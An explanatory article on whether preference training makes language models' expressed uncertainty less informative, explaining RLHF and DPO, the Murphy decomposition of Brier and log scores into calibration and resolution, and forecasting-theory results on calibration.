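# Does Preference Training Make Language Models' Uncertainty Less Informative?

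## What does it mean for a language model to express uncertainty well?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (usually a word or part of a word), given the text so far. It writes by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing writing. The resulting base model will continue almost any document, but it is an erratic assistant because it may follow a question with more questions in the same style instead of an answer. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful in conversation.

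A model that answers 80% of questions correctly is much more useful if its users can tell which answers to check. So it matters whether the model's signs of confidence track its chances of being right. Researchers suspect that preference training, a stage of post-training, interferes with these signs, but they disagree about whether it makes models hedge or overclaim.

### How preference training works

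Preference training tunes a model on comparisons between answers. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. They then trained the base model to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised tuning, comes before any training on preferences.

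Next, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs in which one answer was preferred to the other. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. Only differences in r are meaningful. Under the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model), the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so raters split evenly when the rewards are equal, and 73% choose A when its reward is higher by 1. Training adjusts the network to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices, but the fit is limited because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

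In the last step, the tuned model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. With enough of this training, the model would produce whatever strange text the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the tuned model drifts from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the model can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

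Reward minus penalty has an exact optimum. If the starting model gives answer y the probability p₀(y), the ideal trained model gives it

p₁(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Take two answers that start at even odds, and suppose 73% of raters prefer the first, so that its reward is higher by 1. With β = 1 the trained model gives the first answer 73%. With β = 0.2 it gives the first answer more than 99%. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is true. Truth gets in only so far as raters notice it and reward it.

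Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimization (DPO) by solving this formula for the reward. The result is β · log(p₁(y)/p₀(y)), up to a constant that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore optimize the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each recorded pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, with extra weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

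Preference training is now one of several training stages. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLHF as still the dominant method for matching models to human preferences, while much of the training on mathematics and code uses a second kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the answer.

### Where a model's uncertainty shows

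*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) includes a puzzle in which a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and it is not in the white one. The question is whether it is in the blue one. Nothing favours either remaining box, so the right confidence in "yes" is one half. The puzzle is useful because for most questions nobody can say what confidence the evidence warrants.

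A model's uncertainty about the pencil can show in its token confidence, the probability it gives to the words of its answer. In this case, that is the probability of "Yes" as the next token, and 0.5 would be about right. Longer answers need some averaging, because multiplying token probabilities lowers the score of longer answers; *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean over tokens. "Yes", "It is" and "In the blue box" also split the probability between them, even though they mean the same thing. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that uncertainty should be computed over meanings. They class token probabilities as a white-box signal, one that requires access to the model's internals. The remaining channels need only the model's text.

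Users can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A good reply to the puzzle would give a score of 50. The model generates this score as text, so it may not match the token probability.

A model also shows confidence through its wording, such as whether it says the pencil "might be" or "is" in the blue box. This stated confidence can be indirect. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method called LACIE that separates explicit markers, such as "I'm not sure", from implicit ones, such as giving many details or mentioning someone's expertise.

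One can also ask the model the same question twenty times, with random sampling, and count the answers. Nineteen yeses suggest that the model has a settled answer, and ten suggest that it doesn't. If the model replies with one word, the count is only a noisy estimate of token confidence. Sampling becomes useful when the model reasons at length first, because many different texts can then lead to the same answer.

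Finally, the model can decline to answer by saying "I don't know." This is the crudest of the channels, because it shows only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold, and training may shift that threshold.

These channels can disagree widely within one model. Mazzaccara and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 300 stories like the pencil puzzle in which the evidence left the answer open. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it had the option of "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem. Only a 5 counted as certain, and the model had to give the score without first writing an answer, so a 5 could also mean it was certain that the story left the answer open. This doesn't affect the gap between 14% and 27%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence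 to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in four models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than confidence computed from the output probabilities, yet each independently helped to predict when a model would abstain. A claim that preference training "hurts calibration" is therefore incomplete without specifying which channel is meant.

### Calibration, resolution and sharpness

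It is incomplete in a second way, because calibration is only one of the things that can go wrong. Meteorologists distinguished these problems long ago. In a hypothetical town, it rains on 120 out of 400 days, or 30%, and five people forecast rain there.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | How often it then rains | Calibration | Sharpness | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac reader | 30% every day | 30% | perfect | none | none |
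| Expert | 90% on 100 days, 10% on 300 | 90% and 10% | perfect | high | high |
| Timid expert | 45% and 25%, on the same days | 90% and 10% | poor, too cautious | low | high |
| Brash expert | 99% and 1%, on the same days | 90% and 10% | poor, too bold | very high | high |
| Bluffer | 90% and 10%, on random days | 30% either way | very poor | high | none |

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that it rains nine times in ten when the forecast is 90%. Someone who reads long-term averages from an almanac passes this test as well as an expert does, without looking at the sky. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a forecaster who uses only long-term averages with an ideal weather model, and attributes the whole difference between them to the information behind their forecasts.

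Resolution measures that information as it reaches the listener, by how much the true frequency of rain varies across the probabilities given. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, points out that forecasts can have resolution even when they are wrong, as the timid expert's do. A listener who keeps records will learn that this forecaster's "45%" means 90%, and can correct for it. Keeping records of the almanac reader's forecasts would not help the listener tell which days will be wet.

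Sharpness is the closeness of the forecasts to 0 and 1. It is a property of the forecasts alone, and one can compute it without knowing whether it ever rained. By itself it is worth little, as the bluffer shows, and *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) makes the general point that a perfectly sharp forecast may lie far from the outcome. Among calibrated forecasts, however, the sharper one does carry more information, because the stated probabilities are then the true frequencies. (Proper scores, such as the Brier score, turn all this into numbers.)

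For a language model, the equivalent of rain is a correct answer, and the base rate is the share of all its answers that are correct. To express uncertainty well, a model needs both high resolution and good calibration. If it can have only one, resolution is better to keep, because a user or developer can correct the stated confidence levels afterwards but can't restore distinctions between answers that the model no longer makes.

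### Two rival hypotheses

The hedging hypothesis is that training a model to please raters or to be safe makes it more cautious. An early version appears in the InstructGPT paper. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT's answer began by claiming that nobody could predict the result accurately, then went through the relevant factors before describing the pumpkin's destruction. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions to reward epistemic humility had led contractors to reward hedging, and that the reward model had learned this preference. Their explanation is a guess about a hand-picked example, but the mechanism is plausible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also lists vagueness among the features that preference models can rely on too heavily, and papers on forecasting have since stated the hypothesis more quantitatively.

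The overclaiming hypothesis also starts from raters' preferences, but assumes different ones. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay, argues that raters often pick a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one full of qualifications, so the trained model defaults to assertion. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a second reason to expect overclaiming, which doesn't depend on raters liking confidence. It derives from the optimum given above that RLHF and DPO concentrate probability on whichever answer the majority prefers, so token confidence should be high almost regardless of accuracy. Both are predictions about the effects of training, which need to be tested by separate measurements.

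The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about both sharpness and calibration. Hedging should make probabilities less sharp by pulling them towards the middle or the base rate, and overclaiming should make them sharper by pushing them towards the extremes. If the model was calibrated to begin with, the claims it puts at 60% after hedging might come true 80% of the time, and the claims it puts at 95% after overclaiming might come true 70% of the time. If it was already overconfident, some hedging would improve its calibration.

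Neither hypothesis, as usually stated, determines what happens to resolution. A model that hedges more can still show which answers are more likely to be right if it moves every probability towards the base rate but keeps their order. That information is lost if it hedges equally on easy and hard questions. The same is true of overclaiming, which preserves the information if better answers still get higher probabilities but loses it if every answer gets 95%. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. Any calibration test will detect its overconfidence if it says 95% about every answer, but it will pass if it says 70% about every answer, even though its confidence is just as useless for telling good answers from bad.

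Both hypotheses could also hold at once, in different channels. A model can give 99% probability to the words "it depends".

### What a comparison with the base model tests

Much of the literature relies on comparing a base model with its chat version. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) both summarise the results as showing that base models are reasonably calibrated and that post-training damages their calibration. But this comparison measures the combined effect of all post-training stages, including supervised tuning and, in many recent models, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Even InstructGPT's preference stage included further training on ordinary pretraining text.

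The other training stages can change confidence by themselves. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) further trained an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways, none of them preference training. They measured its token-level confidence before it began to reason, then calculated how often a problem it went on to solve had received higher confidence than one it failed (the AUROC, for which chance is 0.5). On the MATH500 mathematics problems, the original model scored 0.61. The score was 0.58 after supervised tuning on worked solutions, 0.73 after distillation from a stronger model, and 0.26 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which means the reinforcement-trained model was usually more confident on problems it failed than on ones it solved. Yet confidence measured over the finished reasoning was most useful in this model. Keeping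 only its most confident tenth of attempts before a majority vote raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 57.4% to 62.8%.

The chat format is a further confound when comparing base and instruction-tuned models. Base models have no assistant turn, so the format usually changes along with the model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* attributes part of the loss of calibration to this format, because instruction-tuned models give an answer more confidence when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

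To isolate the effect of preference training, one would compare the checkpoints from just before and just after that stage, using the same questions and format. A looser comparison can show that a chat model's confidence is worse than its base model's, but not which training stage made it worse.

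## How do the Brier and log scores separate calibration from information?

Comparing a model before and after preference training is useful only if the comparison distinguishes a loss of information from a change of labels. Calibration alone can't distinguish them, since the almanac reader and the expert are both perfectly calibrated. An average penalty per answer can distinguish them if the penalty is of the right kind. Meteorologists developed this method for weather forecasts, and it also applies to language models, with correct answers in place of rain.

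### Two proper scores

Let p be the confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is (p − y)². The log score, or log loss, is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, measured in nats. Lower is better for both. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 on Brier and 0.105 nats on log loss, and a wrong one scores 0.81 and 2.303 nats.

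Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty from reporting its true probability. To see why, suppose an answer is right with probability c and the model gives it confidence p. The expected Brier score is

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = c(1 − c) + (p − c)².

The forecaster has no influence on the first term, and the second is zero only when p = c. The expected log loss has the same form:

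−c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p) = H(c) + KL(c‖p).

Here H(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c) is the entropy of an event with probability c. The other term, KL(c‖p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)), is the same KL divergence used as the drift penalty in RLHF. It too is zero only when p = c. Some reasonable-looking penalties, such as the plain distance |p − y|, reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Under that penalty, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

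The two scores differ mainly near the extremes. Under the Brier score, a confidence that is 9 percentage points too high adds 0.0081 to the expected loss wherever it occurs. Under the log score, saying 59% when the truth is 50% adds 0.016 nats, while saying 99% when the truth is 90% adds 0.144, about nine times as much. If an event occurs that the forecaster gave zero probability, the average log loss is infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log loss. A language model that gives 100% confidence to even one wrong answer would also have an infinite average log loss. Anyone who applies log loss to stated confidence therefore has to cap the extremes first, and the result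 depends partly on the cap.

With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up squared errors over all of them, so a forecast can score better than another despite giving the actual outcome a lower probability. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match that Brazil wins. A forecast of 50% for a win, 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss gets a better Brier score than one of 55%, 45% and 0%. The log score uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so it favours the second forecast. Because the Brier score sums over all outcomes, computing it over four multiple-choice options also differs from computing it on a model's confidence in its chosen option. Only the latter bears directly on whether the model can tell when it is right.

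### Splitting the scores

We can sort a model's answers into groups by their confidence. Group k contains a share w_k of the answers, all with confidence p_k, and a fraction c_k of them are correct. By the identity above, the average Brier score within the group is c_k(1 − c_k) + (p_k − c_k)². Averaging over the groups, weighted by w_k, gives two terms. The average of (p_k − c_k)² is the calibration error. The average of c_k(1 − c_k) is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who hears the confidence and knows from experience how often answers with that confidence are correct.

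Without hearing any confidence, that listener would know only the base rate b and face an uncertainty of b(1 − b). The c_k average out to b, so the average of c_k(1 − c_k) is smaller than b(1 − b) by exactly the variance of the c_k. This gives the full split:

Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ w_k(c_k − b)² + Σ w_k(p_k − c_k)².

The three terms are base-rate uncertainty, resolution and calibration error. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this partition in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Much of the later literature confusingly calls calibration error "reliability", so a higher reliability value means worse calibration. Statisticians also call calibration error "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination".

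The resolution term doesn't contain the stated confidence p_k. Confidences affect it only by sorting answers into groups. The timid expert sorts answers into the same groups as the expert but states different confidences for them, so the two have exactly the same resolution.

Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score splits in this way. The log-score version is

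Log loss = H(b) − Σ w_k KL(c_k‖b) + Σ w_k KL(c_k‖p_k).

For the log score, entropy replaces b(1 − b), and KL divergences replace squared distances. The resolution term becomes the mutual information between a model's confidence and its correctness, which is the average number of nats a listener learns about whether an answer is correct from hearing the confidence.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter derivation that makes the terms easier to interpret. It compares the average scores of three sets of forecasts: the issued forecasts, corrected forecasts that replace each p_k with the observed c_k, and the constant base rate. Calibration error is the improvement in average score from the issued forecasts to the corrected ones. Resolution is the improvement from the base rate to the corrected forecasts.

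### Five ways of being confident

Suppose a model is asked equal numbers of easier and harder questions. It gets 90% of the easier ones and 30% of the harder ones right, so its base rate is 0.6. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.240 for the Brier score and 0.673 nats for the log score. Five versions of the model give identical answers and differ only in their confidence.

| Version | Confidence, easier / harder | Resolution (Brier) | Calibration error (Brier) | Brier score | Resolution (log) | Calibration error (log) | Log loss |
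|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.468 |
| Constant | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Shrunk halfway | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.090 | 0.0225 | 0.1725 | 0.205 | 0.060 | 0.528 |
| Inflated | 0.99 / 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.049 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.164 | 0.632 |
| Uniformly sure | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.3625 | 0 | 0.556 | 1.229 |

The shrunk version moves each confidence halfway towards the base rate. Both confidences are then 0.15 away from the true rates, so the calibration error is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the Brier score is 0.240 − 0.090 + 0.0225 = 0.1725.

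The uniformly sure version is the sharpest, but it has no resolution. One way to measure sharpness is the average of p(1 − p), which is the expected Brier score if the forecaster's probabilities are true. Smaller values mean sharper forecasts. The uniformly sure version has an expected score of 0.0475 but an actual score of 0.3625. The shrunk version's actual score of 0.1725 is better than its expected score of 0.2175. The informed and constant versions are calibrated, so their actual scores equal their expected scores of 0.150 and 0.240.

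Hedging that preserves the ranking worsens calibration but doesn't change resolution. The shrunk version does better than the constant version on both the Brier and log scores, even though it is off by 15 percentage points on every question and the constant version is perfectly calibrated. The shrunk version's error is also easy to correct, since doubling each number's distance from 0.6 turns 0.75 and 0.45 back into 0.90 and 0.30.

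The same holds for overclaiming. The inflated version is overconfident on both kinds of question but still gives them different confidence levels, so after correction it would match the informed version. The uniformly sure version gives both kinds the same confidence, so after correction it would be no better than the constant version.

The two scores rank these five versions in the same order, but they can disagree. Changing the inflated version's 99% to 99.9% would barely raise its Brier score, from 0.199 to 0.200, but would raise its log loss from 0.632 to 0.743, which is worse than the constant version's.

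Suppose the model hedges so strongly that the two confidences shrink to 0.603 and 0.597. Resolution is still 0.090, but calibration error has grown to 0.088, and the Brier score is 0.238. If both confidences then move to 0.600, calibration error and resolution drop to zero and the Brier score is 0.240. This small change makes a model that looked badly miscalibrated look perfectly calibrated, although its users are about equally badly off before and after. In theory, recalibration can recover the information as long as the two confidences differ at all. But a model that states whole percentages would report both 0.603 and 0.597 as 60%, so in practice the information disappears before hedging is complete.

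### What rescaling can and cannot restore

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, state the limit in general terms. Any correction applied after the fact is a function of the stated confidence, so it must treat two answers with the same confidence alike. The best possible correction replaces each confidence with how often answers at that confidence are correct, which removes all the calibration error and nothing else. If a model assigns 60% confidence both to questions it gets right 90% of the time and to questions it gets right 30% of the time, no such correction can separate the two groups.

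They also split the remaining loss into two parts. The "grouping" loss comes from giving the same confidence to cases that differ, and the irreducible loss comes from what nobody could have predicted from the available information. If the kind of question is the only information available, the constant version's Brier score of 0.240 consists of 0.090 of grouping loss and 0.150 of irreducible loss. The uniformly sure version has the same two losses plus 0.1225 of calibration error.

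Grouping loss is harder to measure than resolution because it requires knowing how well the best forecaster with the same information would have done. Resolution can be calculated from confidences and outcomes alone, but it measures only the information that reached the listener. If a model's stated confidence has no resolution, its token probabilities may still distinguish answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, but someone who sees only the stated number cannot recover that information.

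A model can also lose only part of its information. Suppose the informed version mixes up the two kinds of question one time in five, assigning 90% confidence when it should assign 30%, and vice versa. Answers with 90% confidence are then right 78% of the time, and answers with 30% confidence are right 42% of the time. Resolution falls from 0.090 to 0.032, and the Brier score rises to 0.222. Recalibrating to 78% and 42% lowers the score to 0.208, still well above the original 0.150. This noise looks like overconfidence on a calibration plot, but correcting the overconfidence reverses only a small part of the increase in the Brier score.

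Standard corrections preserve the order of the confidences. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of each confidence by one constant and adds another, and with suitable constants it would restore the shrunk version exactly. Temperature scaling uses only a multiplier. When temperature is applied to the scores of several answer options at once, as it often is, it keeps the order of the options within a question but can change which of two questions gets the higher top probability. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that a correction that never reverses the order leaves the ranking intact except for ties. For example, rounding to the nearest 10% or capping everything at 95% never reverses two answers but can give them the same confidence.

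*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), an earlier paper with the same main title as the solar-flare study, scores forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, over 86 days. The constant base rate would have scored 0.244. The European weather centre's ensemble, a leading forecasting system, did worse, at 0.266, because its calibration error of 0.066 outweighed its resolution of 0.044. A statistically corrected version of the same ensemble did better, at 0.232. Its calibration error was lower, at 0.018, but so was its resolution, at 0.030. With only 86 days, that drop in resolution may be chance. Still, a forecast can become less informative while its calibration and overall score improve, and the overall score alone would not show the loss.

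### Refinement and the meanings of "sharpness"

DeGroot and Fienberg proposed a strict criterion in 1982 for when one forecaster knows more than another, and Bröcker extends it. Forecaster A is *sufficient* for forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could use them, with random draws where necessary, to produce forecasts that have the same statistical relation to the outcomes as B's. If A is sufficient for B and both are calibrated, A is at least as *refined* as B. The informed version of the model can imitate the constant one by always saying 60%, and the confused one by mixing up its own labels one time in five, but neither of them can imitate the informed version.

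Bröcker proves that a forecaster who is sufficient for another has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score, so resolution is more than an artefact of squaring errors. But if neither forecaster can imitate the other, which one has more resolution may depend on the score. And if either is miscalibrated, the less informed one may get the better overall score, as happened in Niamey.

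*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the other classic formulation, which is to maximise sharpness *subject to calibration*. This was a response to a weakness of calibration checks. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 forecasts, a standard check could not distinguish an ideal forecaster from one who used only long-run averages, or from two others whose forecasts were distorted. The calibration condition is needed because maximising sharpness alone would favour the uniformly sure model. Among calibrated forecasters, greater sharpness means greater resolution, because the average of p(1 − p) equals base-rate uncertainty minus resolution.

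Authors define sharpness differently. Gneiting and colleagues use the word for a property of the forecasts alone. Bröcker notes that some people use it for the resolution term, which depends on outcomes. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) follows a terminology in which sharpness is the average of c_k(1 − c_k), which forecasters want to be small. In the same terminology, "refinement" is the variance of the forecasts and doesn't depend on whether one forecaster could imitate another. Of the five versions, the uniformly sure one is the sharpest by Gneiting and colleagues' definition and ties for the least sharp by the other two definitions of sharpness.

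### Estimating the terms from data

Token probabilities can be different for every answer, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compute the terms from the bins. The choice of bins can matter a lot. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan plotted calibration for one set of forecasts at Niamey using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three plots looked drastically different.

Bins also merge cases that the forecaster kept apart. Suppose a model gives 62% confidence to answers that are right 78% of the time, and 78% confidence to an equal number of answers that are right 62% of the time. In a single bin from 60% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated and the difference in accuracy between the two groups is hidden. Siegert explains that binned terms often don't add up to the actual Brier score, because they are the terms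 for a forecaster who replaces every forecast with its bin's average.

Small samples inflate both calibration error and resolution, because observed frequencies scatter around the true ones and the formulas square the differences. For example, adding a tiny random jitter to the constant model's 60% answers could spread them over ten bins. With 200 questions, 20 in each bin, the expected calibration error would be about 0.012 and the expected resolution about 0.011, although the true values are practically zero. If every answer had its own bin, each bin would be 0% or 100% correct, and even this uninformative forecaster would appear to have the maximum possible resolution.

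Siegert (2014), *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, reports a more ordinary case, a simulation of 250 forecasts with six possible values, repeated 100 times. The true calibration error was 0.034 and the true resolution 0.029, and the usual estimates of both were about 0.003 too high on average. A published correction removed most of this bias but sometimes produced negative values. It did not reduce random error, which was the larger problem. The estimate of resolution had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across runs, more than a quarter of the true value. Comparisons between two models on a few hundred questions can therefore easily miss a real loss of resolution or show one that doesn't exist.

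Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan use isotonic regression instead of choosing bins. It fits the best curve that never slopes downwards. The procedure sorts answers from least to most confident and starts with each as its own group. Whenever a group has a smaller share of correct answers than the less confident group next to it, the two merge, until the shares never fall as confidence rises. Each group's final share becomes the corrected forecast for its answers, and Siegert's three-way comparison then gives the terms. They always add up and are never negative. Small samples still bias them, because when a term's true value is zero, its estimate can't fall below zero and so is too high on average.

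The isotonic version also assumes that higher confidence means a better chance of being right. When that holds for a set of distinct confidence levels, its terms match Murphy's exactly. The terms differ when a model is more confident on the questions it is less likely to get right. Suppose a sixth version assigns 30% confidence to the easier questions and 90% to the harder ones. Murphy's formula gives it the full resolution of 0.090, because a listener who knows about the reversal could exploit it. Isotonic regression merges both groups at 60% and gives zero resolution. This can happen with real models. The reinforcement-trained model of Li and colleagues, for instance, tended to be more confident on problems it failed.

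### ECE and AUROC

Most papers on language models report neither split. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. ECE corresponds to the calibration term, with absolute gaps instead of squared ones, and has no term for resolution. The informed and constant versions both have an ECE of zero. The shrunk version has an ECE of 0.15, so it ranks below the constant version even though the shrunk version is more useful both before and after correction. ECE also has the same problems with binning. Dimitriadis and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, quote a review warning that an analyst can fudge results through the choice of bins.

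AUROC has the opposite limitation. It is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, so it depends only on the ranking. The informed, shrunk and inflated versions all score 0.8125 (counting ties as half), and the constant and uniformly sure versions both score 0.5. AUROC needs no bins and works even when confidence is a 1-to-5 rating. But it isn't generally a proper score, as Prati and Johari (2026) observe in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, and a model can get a perfect AUROC with numbers that make no sense as probabilities.

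AUROC and resolution are close relatives. Pick two answers at random and let c and c′ be the true frequencies behind their confidences. Resolution is half the average of (c − c′)². If higher confidence always goes with a higher frequency, then

AUROC = ½ + (average of |c − c′|) / (4b(1 − b)).

Resolution and AUROC can disagree because the formula for resolution squares the differences and the one for AUROC doesn't. For example, a calibrated model that also has a base rate of 0.6 might say 0% on a quarter of its answers and 80% on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.8125, the same as the informed version's, but its resolution is 0.120 instead of 0.090 because squaring gives more weight to the 0% answers. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) analyses the Gini index, a close relative of AUROC, and finds that it weights errors differently for each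 forecaster. The paper recommends Murphy's resolution term for ranking forecasters. AUROC is still reasonable for detecting whether a training stage scrambled the order of a model's confidences.

All these measures become harder to interpret when training changes the answers. Resolution can't exceed b(1 − b), so its maximum is 0.240 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. A fall in resolution may therefore mean only that the model makes fewer mistakes. Dividing resolution by base-rate uncertainty helps, but MacKay argues that there is no fair way to compare scores across sets of events with different frequencies. The overall score is the most misleading. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence has zero resolution, but its Brier score of 0.090 is much better than the informed version's 0.150.

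## Can a model be well calibrated and still say almost nothing?

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the calibration criterion its standard form and remarked that it is easy to meet, since a forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain meets it. Later work showed that a forecaster can meet it without knowing even that frequency.

### Calibration without knowledge

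If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, a malicious rainmaker who knows the rule and the forecaster's record can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points. Oakes (1985) had already proved that no fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence of weather.

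Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring forecasts and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together, whatever the weather. The rainmaker may know the method and all past forecasts, but not today's random draw. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result couldn't be true, and it was published seven years after the technical report.

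Hart's own short proof treats forecasting as a game. The rainmaker picks the weather, and the forecaster picks from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, trying to keep the average gap between the forecast and the frequency of rain small. In an easy version, the rainmaker must reveal their strategy, including any probabilities in it, before play begins. The forecaster can then calculate each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days with a forecast of 70%, the true chance was between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck shifts the frequency by only about another 5 points, so the gap is at most about 10 points.

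This shows that for every rainmaker there is a forecasting strategy that does well. The theorem requires a single strategy that does well against every rainmaker, which doesn't follow in general. Hart's example is that every child has a mother, but there is no mother of all children. Von Neumann's minimax theorem makes the step valid in a finite game between two players who may randomise. This game is finite because the forecasts lie on a grid and the number of days is fixed, so one randomised strategy guarantees the same small gap against all possible weather. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected error of 1/N, which means 1,000 days for 10 percentage points and a million days for 1 point.

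### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass many other tests besides calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved this for any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and almost never fails a forecaster who states the true probabilities. The ignorant forecaster can pass with the same high probability, whatever the weather. The reason is much the same as before. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, they could announce its true probabilities and almost always pass. A minimax theorem then shows that one forecasting strategy works whatever strategy the rainmaker uses. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known ones, as Foster and Vohra (2011) explain in *Calibration*.

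Some tests get round the theorem. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that some tests do defeat ignorant forecasters, but these tests must use what a forecaster would have predicted in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving hard computational problems. In this test, the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors, and the forecaster must give the correct factors a high probability.

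The most practical solution is to compare forecasters with each other. Proper scores do this well, as Foster and Vohra note, but they can't show whether a single forecaster is good, because the best attainable score depends on how unpredictable the weather is, which the tester doesn't know. For the same reason, a language model's Brier score is more informative when compared with another model's score on the same answers.

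### Gaining calibration without losing information

A forecaster with expertise could become calibrated by switching to one of these randomised strategies, but would have to ignore that expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, asked whether a forecaster can become calibrated and still use their expertise. In their terms, expertise lies in how a forecaster sorts days into bins, and calibration error comes from wrong labels on the bins.

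With hindsight, calibration error can be removed by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency. Foster and Hart's procedure does nearly the same thing in real time, replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days when the forecaster said the same thing. Suppose a forecaster says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. The forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly, but their percentages add a calibration error of 1/16. After each forecast has been used once, the procedure replaces 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%.

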